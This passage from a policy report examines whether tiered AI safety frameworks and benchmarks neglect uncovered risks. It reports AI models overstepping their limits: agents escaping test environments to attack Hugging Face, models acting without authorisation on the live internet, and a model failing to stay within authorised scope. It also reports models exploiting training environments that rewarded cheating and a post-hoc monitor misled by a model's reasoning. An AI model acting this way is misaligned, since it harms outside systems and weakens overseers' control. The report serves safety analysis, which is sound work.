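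On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### A gap in where developers looked

In all these cases, the developers or testers were measuring cyber capability but not watching the tests themselves closely enough. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI used software to scan models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

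Whether the hazard was in scope depends on how one reads the companies' aims. Anthropic's roadmap, as of June, aimed to prevent dangerous use of its models "via product surfaces and within Anthropic itself", which does not include a contractor's test environment. But the roadmap also set the goal that models should not "autonomously cause harm", with no limit on where. Anthropic's August Risk Report had a section on misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

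The coverage gap was therefore more in the conditions examined than in the list of hazards. Anthropic's policies listed misalignment, so counting their topics would not have revealed the problem.

The testing itself also caused some of the harm. Developers have to test a model to apply a capability threshold, and a cyber test gives the clearest result with the safeguards off. An accident during testing adds to uncovered harm in the break-even calculation at the start of this report, even if nobody diverts effort from uncovered risks. Frameworks are only partly responsible, because developers have other reasons to find out what their models can do.

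### Misconfiguration, contractor error and haste

Misconfiguration and contractor error explain a lot about Anthropic's four incidents. The same contractor built all the tests, and Anthropic believes that none of the breaches would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but by September it had changed its mind. It now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic had described milder forms of both behaviors in earlier publications, but its pre-release checks had not shown that they could be this severe.

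Misconfiguration explains the other cases less well. OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown software flaws, and the British testers had provided internet access on purpose. An open connection also doesn't explain why the January breach went undiscovered until August.

There is direct evidence of haste at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including some that rewarded cheating. It suspects that flaws it missed contributed to the incidents. OpenAI resumed cyber tests two days after staff discovered that agents had taken over a shared service. That looks hasty now, although those leading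 the response did not know about the warning from May.

Haste can damage work on the risks a safety framework covers as well as those it leaves out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse in the work that Anthropic's framework puts first. From May 2025 until April 2026, filters against help with biological weapons did not run on these chats. If a company neglects a risk at the centre of its framework, it has problems that a shift of attention towards covered risks cannot explain.

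Showing displacement would require signs that a developer would have monitored its tests more closely if its framework had not demanded other work. The closest evidence is OpenAI's admission that its monitoring had concentrated on internal coding rather than research. But OpenAI was describing where it added protection first, as carmakers did with the driver's side in the small overlap test, not a loss of protection elsewhere. Neither company's account describes cutting or postponing test monitoring to meet a framework's requirements. The evidence fits selective improvement, combined with haste and poor communication, better than it fits displacement.

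### How attention moved afterwards

The incidents quickly drew money and staff to the neglected area. OpenAI shut down the internal model behind most of the attack, moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or tests. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

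Anthropic paused its cyber tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments, then resumed most of this work under new rules. By default, contractors must now run cyber tests without internet access, tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor it in real time. They should also confirm that each task can be solved, since agents stuck on impossible tasks tend to look for workarounds.

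Anthropic also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic describes this as part of an effort its security team began in early April, though ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as one of the changes that followed the breaches. Some researchers also moved to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Most teams had met the targets for returning to their old jobs by early summer, before anyone knew about the breaches.

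The transfer shows that a large increase in safety effort can come from product work rather than from other safety work, but that more effort does not guarantee wider scope. Anthropic concedes that the campaign "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties. That gap predates the campaign, since the first breach happened in January.

It is unclear whether the shift towards safety slowed the development of more capable models. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research. METR estimated that benchmark scores at Anthropic had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Most of that period came before the July disclosures, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effect of the pauses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI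 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

The new attention may also be too narrow. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise like the ones that went wrong, and OpenAI is training its agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised peers. Both companies acknowledge that future incidents may look different. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen worked reliably. But one type that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the Claude Mythos 5 breach because it relied on the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

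### Investigations start from failures

Accident reports leave out the accidents that measurement prevented, so they cannot show whether companies with frameworks have fewer accidents than companies without them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects Texas City with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. That fire shows that the reforms after 2005 did not prevent every accident, but there are no reports of any fires they did prevent.

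Anthropic's searches improve on most accident evidence by providing a denominator, which makes it possible to estimate roughly how often its tests led to a breach. The first search missed a case, so its count was too low. The searches also can't show how many breaches would have occurred if Anthropic had never had a framework.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Judging the decision of 27 June fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company had improved its monitors using what it learned about this attack from the investigation, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

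The outside reviewers of the AI incidents had much less freedom than the Chemical Safety Board. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's own investigation, so it lacked much of the information needed to study displacement. METR later called for independent root cause investigations with access to staff, complete transcripts and training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access for a separate investigation of its four incidents, lasting at least eight weeks.

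An experiment by Anthropic comes closest to showing what prevention achieved. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating had been rewarded or could have been. Its quality checks are meant to fix or remove most of these environments. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before that training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's released models. This suggests that the checks prevented some harm, even though they failed to prevent the breaches. However, the experiment is evidence about quality control in training, and it cannot show whether a tiered framework made developers more or less careful about the risks the framework leaves out.

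## What the tiered AI frameworks cover and omit

Frontier safety frameworks assign levels to a few dangers that could kill many people or destabilise societies, mainly biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. They leave out most of the harms that AI already causes, and few companies commit to searching for dangers that nobody has listed yet. There is much less evidence that these omissions led to neglect, partly because developers publish little about how they divide staff and computing power between risks.

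### Which risks trigger levels

The table compares three documents. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on severe risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* separately to meet Californian and European rules. "Tracked" means that OpenAI tests for the risk and requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level.

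| Risk | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's own policy | OpenAI's legal framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Not tracked | Named, but the tiers centre on biological and chemical threats |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
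| Sabotage or loss of control | Threshold | Some aspects under research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold | Removed in 2025 | Named, without tiers |
| Discrimination, privacy, mental health | Left to other policies | Not tracked | Not named |

OpenAI is rewriting its safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the existing policy on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability.

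Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet the company tests its models' cyber abilities on a large scale. Its list of thresholds is therefore a poor guide to its testing effort. But without a cyber threshold, no result from those tests triggers stronger safeguards under the policy by itself.

Anthropic's earlier thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but since the February 2026 rewrite they have named only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI explains its own lighter emphasis on nuclear weapons by saying that much of the knowledge needed to build one is classified, so a company cannot fully study the threat by itself. It adds that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. Governments already guard both the knowledge and the material, so a private framework that barely covers them may leave a smaller gap than the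 table makes it seem.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It takes an exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. Meta's February 2025 framework had thresholds only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons.

### How manipulation left OpenAI's policy and returned

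In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to track several categories of catastrophic risk, including persuasion, through evaluations and other monitoring. A model would reach the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as focusing more sharply on the risks that matter most. To be included, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria and that the framework was only one part of its wider safety work.

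The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced by this. He accepted that society as a whole has to address many of the problems that persuasive AI creates, but thought OpenAI still had to address some of them. He also objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a Research Category, the lesser status it gives to dangers it doesn't yet understand well enough to track. The old framework had covered persuasion, which most other companies' frameworks left out.

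By May 2026, OpenAI was covering manipulation again, in its legal framework. The document names influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion. But its section on tiers has only three sentences on manipulation and sets no tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring a model in use is a better defence than testing it before release.

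That argument has some force. The damage from an influence campaign depends on how many accounts take part and who reads them, and a company can see signs of this in its customers' activity but not in a test. A threshold would still help a company decide when it must strengthen its monitoring. Monitoring also happens after release, when the company can no longer use its easiest way of preventing the harm, which is to withhold the model.

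Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. Since the two developers judged the same hazard differently, the difficulty of measuring it can't fully explain why OpenAI left it out.

None of this establishes that tiered frameworks draw attention away from the risks they omit. One would need to know how much testing and monitoring of manipulation OpenAI did before and after April 2025 to establish that.

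### Risks that are hard to measure

OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable could leave some risks untracked permanently, because a framework that won't track a risk until good tests exist gives nobody a reason to build them. OpenAI's Research Categories are meant to address this problem. They include autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running without permission, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. How well the categories work depends on whether OpenAI funds research on them as seriously as it funds tests for tracked risks, and it does not publish the figures.

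Anthropic's threshold for automated research has a similar problem. It includes energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research, partly because AI systems are probably strongest there and partly because the other fields are harder to assess. A reader told that a model is below the threshold could easily assume that Anthropic had tested all four fields.

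Hard-to-measure risks are arguably better left out of the tiers, because a level that no one can test for is likely to produce a number or label with little evidence behind it, and readers might trust it. OpenAI takes a middle course on manipulation. In its legal framework, it names the risk, admits that the method for assessing it is immature and describes another defence, so readers at least learn that the work is unfinished.

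Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Because the limits would be based on general ability rather than a list of hazards, they would apply whatever harm a model might do. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were sufficient before a model crossed a limit. The main metric would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. However, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also proposes that the conditions for crossing the first limit focus on whether people can monitor the model, which is a rather narrow safeguard for a limit that applies to all hazards.

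### What moved in Anthropic's policy

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research but narrowed its framework in two other ways. It downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought the abilities it had described would need ASL-3 protection. It also stopped requiring ASL-2 security to withstand distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers.

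The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave sabotage by AI systems a separate threshold. Before then, Anthropic had to make a full case about misaligned models only once they could automate a certain amount of AI research. In May 2026, it redefined its threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.0 of the policy (2026) required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, but damage comparable to the pandemic's is now enough. However, the model must now be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Previously, it only had to give significant help to, for example, a moderately funded team with expert support. A count of topics would miss all of these changes except the new thresholds.

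The rewrite also changed how firmly the policy binds the company. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI judged that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. GovAI welcomed the new public roadmaps and risk reports but noted that they rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

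### SaferAI's marks for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI developers manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. They published a score for each company on each criterion, with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

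Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a company would get if it copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve.

| What the criteria cover | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
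| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| All criteria | 18% | 54% |

Most of the companies scored near zero for commitments to find previously unknown risks. Their frameworks start from fixed categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and don't describe a process for finding other risks. This is the most serious coverage gap the study found, because every other weakness concerns a danger someone has already identified. All twelve companies also scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving conditions an outsider could check. The companies' safeguards against loss of control were mostly research they hoped to do.

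The frameworks also score low on the risks they do list, with a median of only 21% for safeguards. If writing a framework mainly shifted effort from unlisted risks to listed ones, we would expect firm, detailed commitments on the listed ones. The documents instead look thin almost everywhere, which fits an immature field better than one that has concentrated its effort on a few risks.

That inference is weak because Stelling and colleagues scored documents, not practice. A company may do careful work that it never promised in writing, or fail to do what it promised. Anthropic scored highest, yet its filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months. The researchers also acknowledge that they checked whether commitments existed, not how good they were, and that scoring took subjective judgement.

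The ranking also depends on the study's criteria, which are adapted from an earlier risk-management proposal by Campos and colleagues. Siméon Campos co-wrote both. Companies therefore lost marks wherever they had organised their policies on different principles. Someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for software would choose other criteria and get different results. The ranking also predates Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's added legal framework.

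Stelling and colleagues hope that public marks will push companies to improve. The marks might do so, but the easiest way for a company to raise its mark is to add paragraphs to its framework. For example, it can add a sentence promising an open-ended search for new risks. Hiring people to carry out that search would cost a lot and, once the promise was written, would not raise the mark any further.

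Anthropic's risk reports must now explain how the company decided which catastrophic risks to assess, which gives outside reviewers a basis for questioning the list. In December 2026 OpenAI described using AI agents as adversarial auditors to look for bad behaviour in other models, because fixed tests cover only known problems and chosen settings. The agents' findings depend on their methods and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use. The agents look for unknown ways a model might misbehave, so they could still miss unknown ways people might misuse a well-behaved model.

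### Security ladders have the same gaps

RAND's original security levels concern theft of a model's weights. A rival could also profit from algorithmic insights, the research ideas that make a model more capable or cheaper to train. Encryption and locked server rooms do little to protect an idea that an employee can remember and take to a new job. RAND has since set out separate levels for protecting these insights. A laboratory could reach a high level for weights but only a low one for insights, so its "security level" is ambiguous unless it is clear which of the two is meant.

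Splitting the tiers into two sets was a sensible response to a gap, and it did not require anyone to weaken the protection of model weights. But it makes the laboratory's position harder to summarise, which gives the laboratory more freedom to advertise the better of its two results.

A draft standard for SL5, the highest security level for protecting model weights, appeared in March 2026 and explicitly leaves mitigations specific to misaligned AI for later. An AI agent that helps to run a laboratory may already have access that an outside spy would have to work hard to get, so a laboratory could meet a very demanding standard against spies and still be exposed to its own software. Laboratories can act before those mitigations are added. Anthropic's policy, for example, includes a plan to keep central logs of all critical development work and search them for worrying behaviour by insiders,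 including AI systems. The standard would draw attention away from this risk if laboratories put off such work to meet the finished parts sooner, but there is no evidence yet that any has.

### Risk categories fixed in law

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The law defines catastrophe narrowly. An incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and it must result from a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

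Because the damage has to come from a single incident, the definition of "catastrophic" can exclude harm that is large in total. If criminals used a model to defraud 400,000 people of $3,000 each in separate schemes, the victims would lose $1.2 billion, but each scheme would fall far below the threshold. Other laws deal with fraud, but the example shows that "catastrophic" describes how concentrated a harm is as well as how big it is.

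Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework short and vague. A company that volunteers a promise about manipulation takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by making no such promise. Developers therefore have an incentive to cover fewer risks, though the effect on the largest ones may be slight because the fine is small next to their revenue.

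Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also follow a structured process to identify any other systemic risks from their models, considering threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. On paper, this requirement closes the gap that SaferAI found.

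OpenAI's legal framework provides early, limited evidence of the result. OpenAI describes a broad process that draws on its own research, outside experts and government agencies, but it names only the four risks the code had already specified. Perhaps no others met the definition of a systemic risk. A company also has little reason to add a fifth, which would create more work and more requirements it could fail to meet. The document is a public summary of what the European authorities receive, so the full version may go further.

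The law brought manipulation back into an OpenAI framework about a year after the company had removed it from its own. This is good evidence that rules can widen the range of risks that frameworks cover, but weaker evidence that they strengthen protection, because the code calls for measurable tiers and the public document gives none for manipulation.

### The objection that catastrophe crowds out present harm

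*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has crowded out policy discussion of what armed forces already do with AI, such as surveillance and target selection. All three writers are connected with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Other critics say that discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to workers are also neglected. In their view, a company that moves up the tiers of its own framework earns a reputation for safety without having to answer for what its products do today.

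Nobody seriously disputes the coverage gap. The table above has no level for discrimination or surveillance, and SB 53 doesn't require one. Crowding out is harder to establish, because it means that lawmakers and companies would have done more about present harms if they had worried less about catastrophes. They might equally have done nothing, and an argument based on what public debate has omitted can't rule that out.

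Developers reply that they chose their priorities deliberately and deal with other harms elsewhere, as Anthropic does through its usage policy. OpenAI's *Safety* also lists posts on other harms, including updates from late 2026 on preventing violence and new protections for teenagers. Keeping catastrophic risks in a separate document can also protect the attention they get. A team responsible for forty kinds of harm would probably spend most of its time on the ones that customers complain about, rather than on harms that haven't happened yet, such as a pandemic.

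The companies' separate policies on present harms are good evidence that they do something about those harms, but weaker evidence that they treat them as seriously as catastrophic risks. Anthropic's catastrophic-risk policy provides for anonymous reporting of breaches, quarterly updates to the board on those reports, and a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures. These measures apply to that policy, and they would not necessarily reveal if the company's work on social effects shrank by half. A separate policy shows that a company has assigned a risk to someone, but not that this person has enough time and money to address it.

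The developers' reply is weakest on military use. An army that uses a model to choose targets may be an approved customer following its contract, in which case a policy against misuse would not prevent that use. Whether it is a safety problem is partly a political question, and companies have a commercial interest in the answer. On this issue, the critics are right that adding tiers would not help much unless someone other than the seller decided which ones to include.

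### What is known about effort

Without yearly figures for the people and computing power devoted to each risk, there is little evidence, and most of it doesn't suggest that tiered standards and benchmark scores draw attention away from the risks they leave out.

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and spread the work across other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. The displacement theory predicts that companies protect the work their frameworks measure. The Preparedness team did that work, so disbanding it would be an odd fit with the theory.

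The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the new monitoring OpenAI requires for its most capable training runs adds about 20% to the computing power they need. OpenAI could get that extra power by training less, buying more capacity or cutting other research, including safety research. Only cutting other research would be displacement, and OpenAI hasn't said which option it chose.

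In the same episode, a cyber tier may have led to protection against a model that misbehaves for any reason. When OpenAI suspected in August that Astra might reach the Critical cyber level, it began monitoring the model for misalignment and risky actions in all its work as an agent, including training and tests. The policy may have partly built in this link. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on the 2025 policy, noted that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. But OpenAI might have added the monitoring anyway, because the attack on Hugging Face had happened only weeks before.

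Anthropic provides a clearer example of work beyond what a threshold requires. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold that would have required the company to make a case against misalignment. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do with its previous model, because it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that the threshold had been crossed. The threshold seems to have drawn attention to related risks, at least when the company was unsure whether a model had crossed it.

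Anthropic also hopes that public goals will act as a "forcing function" for projects that are hard to fund because they conflict with commercial priorities. If that is right, its framework draws staff and money away from products, not mainly from other safety work. This is the company's own theory, though, and the earlier schedule of tests every three months shows that a requirement can also displace better safety work.

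Page counts in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, would be limited evidence of how much attention each risk gets. Tests for biological weapons fill pages because there are many of them and each needs explaining, whereas a company might fight fraud with a large team that reviews accounts and has no test results to publish. Changes in page counts over time could still be useful. If a developer's section on discrimination, for example, shrank steadily after it adopted a framework, while competitors without one kept theirs, that would be worth investigating.

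### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI appears to have held back a model because of a risk that no capability threshold measures directly. In September 2026 it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a fault in how the model behaves, so a model well below every weapons threshold can still have it and, for example, delete files that its user told it to leave alone.

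OpenAI confirmed in November that it was delaying the model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, as well as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. The company accepts that these requirements slow its releases. Delaying a flagship product is expensive, so the decision is stronger evidence of real concern than adding a paragraph to a policy would be.

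The decision not to release Astra's successor does not refute the displacement claim in general. The existing tiers may have contributed, since Astra had already reached the level at which OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards against misalignment, and its successor was presumably at least as capable. The timing suggests another cause. OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company in July, and *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Fortune, 2026) reports some experts' view that the models involved might already have crossed a line at which OpenAI's rules required a pause. After that, another model that ignored its limits was a legal and political danger as well as a technical one. The decision shows that a developer can act on a risk before a tier requires it to, when that risk has just caused a public disaster. Discrimination and manipulation seldom cause a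 single, identifiable disaster, and a company under less scrutiny might have released the same model.

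## What AI benchmarks cover, and what chasing a score does

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The public benchmarks that developers quote most often would probably have missed this fault, because most of their questions test knowledge rather than behaviour. They also leave out several of the most serious risks in the European Union's code of practice. Many safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. There is less evidence that chasing a score makes anything else worse, and most of it concerns how models behave rather than how developers divide their effort.

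### What six popular benchmarks ask about

The EU code lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that could contribute to large-scale harm. A capability is something a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack. A propensity is a way it tends to behave, such as making things up. In 2025, researchers used this list to classify 194,955 questions from six benchmarks that large developers often cite when they release a model. MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, supplied 59% of the questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied 30%.

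Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The researchers then compared three language models with the experts and chose the closest match, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole set. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. A question could count towards both.

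| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber ability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

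The large numbers overstate coverage. MMLU supplied more than 80% of the hallucination questions because the sorting treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, but a model that gets a date wrong may not know it. The researchers also calculated that 88.2% of questions bear on harmful manipulation, but only by counting hallucination and bias as components of it. Some labels look plainly wrong. For example, the sorting placed about three-quarters of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, under a tendency to use abilities harmfully.

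The zero counts are more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have missed a few questions about self-replication, but it is very unlikely to have missed thousands, and if anything it applied labels too readily.

The main weakness is the choice of benchmarks. Four of the six test general knowledge or reasoning, one tests bias and one tests common misconceptions. A general test would not normally cover whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The researchers left out more specialised tests, many of them confidential, because the public cannot hold a developer to results it never sees. That is a fair reason to study public benchmarks, but it means the count is weak evidence of what developers test in private.

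### Tests built for dangerous capabilities

Developers run separate tests for the dangers that general benchmarks omit. ExploitGym, the cyber test during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, has 898 tasks, compared with 31 cyber questions across all six benchmarks. Anthropic tests its models for the ability to automate AI research and has published a report on how far Claude Opus 4.6 could sabotage its developers' work. A leading developer therefore now examines at least two of the three subjects marked zero in the table. Self-replication is less settled, since OpenAI's policy still treats it as a research topic and does not assign it risk levels.

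These tests also leave out most languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Developers seldom do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, they cover only a few widely used ones.

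Counting languages exaggerates the gap for ordinary users, because the 20 most widely spoken languages account for a far larger share of people than of languages. It doesn't exaggerate the gap for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon can ask in any language the model can handle, and will pick the one in which it refuses least.

### What safety benchmarks look for

Benchmarks designed to measure safety are a fairer test than a general exam, which is easy to criticize. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of these safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched conference papers and preprints for terms such as "fairness", "privacy" and "red teaming", and read in batches until they stopped finding new patterns. They reached that point after 160 benchmarks and continued to 210 to make sure. The sample is broad but not exhaustive,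 and they describe their counts as indicative.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) tested only already documented hazards, usually with fixed prompts. Another 33 looked for new forms of a familiar hazard, for example by generating new ways to get past a model's safeguards. Five covered problems that are well known in other fields but rarely part of safety testing, such as how a model performs on data unlike its training data. Only two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. The company frameworks that SaferAI graded had the same gap.

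Part of this imbalance arises because benchmarks use a fixed set of questions. This allows a fair comparison between models, but nobody can write questions about a hazard they haven't thought of. The omissions become a problem when readers mistake good scores for a complete safety assessment. Only 34% of the benchmarks stated which risks they left out.

The scoring is also crude. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. About two-thirds tested a single prompt and reply, so they could not detect harm that builds up over a long conversation.

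An average pass rate can point developers towards the wrong work. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of prompts that a model failed to refuse by how often people raise the subject in real conversations. Their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, include these two categories. (They come from the paper's appendix, because a table in its main text swaps the results for sexual content and violence.)

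| Category | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real messages | Estimated messages not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 in 91,000 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1 in 87 |

One extra percentage point of refusals would raise a simple average of the categories by the same amount whether it came from sexual content or self-harm. It would stop about 119 times as many messages in the sexual content category, but a bad answer about self-harm can lead to a death. Because the average ignores both frequency and severity, it doesn't help a developer choose which category to improve.

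A trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health in the same paper illustrates a similar point about comparing companies. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These estimates are based on assumed patterns of use, not records of actual harm.

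### Whether a test measures what it claims to

A benchmark can be designed for the right hazard and still measure something else. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language model benchmarks drawn from more than 46,000 conference papers.

About 22% of the benchmarks did not define what they were measuring. Among those that did, nearly half used a definition that other researchers would contest; definitions of "harmlessness" in AI safety work are a typical example. Only 53% presented any evidence that their test was valid, and only 16% used statistics to compare results. Without statistics, a reader can't tell whether a model's rise from 80% to 82% reflects improvement or chance.

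Reusing convenient material can also make benchmark scores misleading. Bean and colleagues describe a mathematics benchmark that reuses an exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so the results would not predict how well a model handles harder ones. Similarly, a model might pass a safety benchmark because it recognises well-known dangerous prompts, but fail when they are reworded.

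The review is only partly about safety, since alignment accounted for 8% of the benchmarks. Its figures are also approximate, because when two experts examined the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

### One grade for twelve hazards

Buyers who cannot read 210 benchmarks may prefer a single grade. MLCommons, a nonprofit with directors from companies and universities, offers one called AILuminate. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, explain how version 1.0 works:

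1. Testers send a general-purpose chatbot prompts that invite dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers. Some prompts are public for practice, and others stay hidden.
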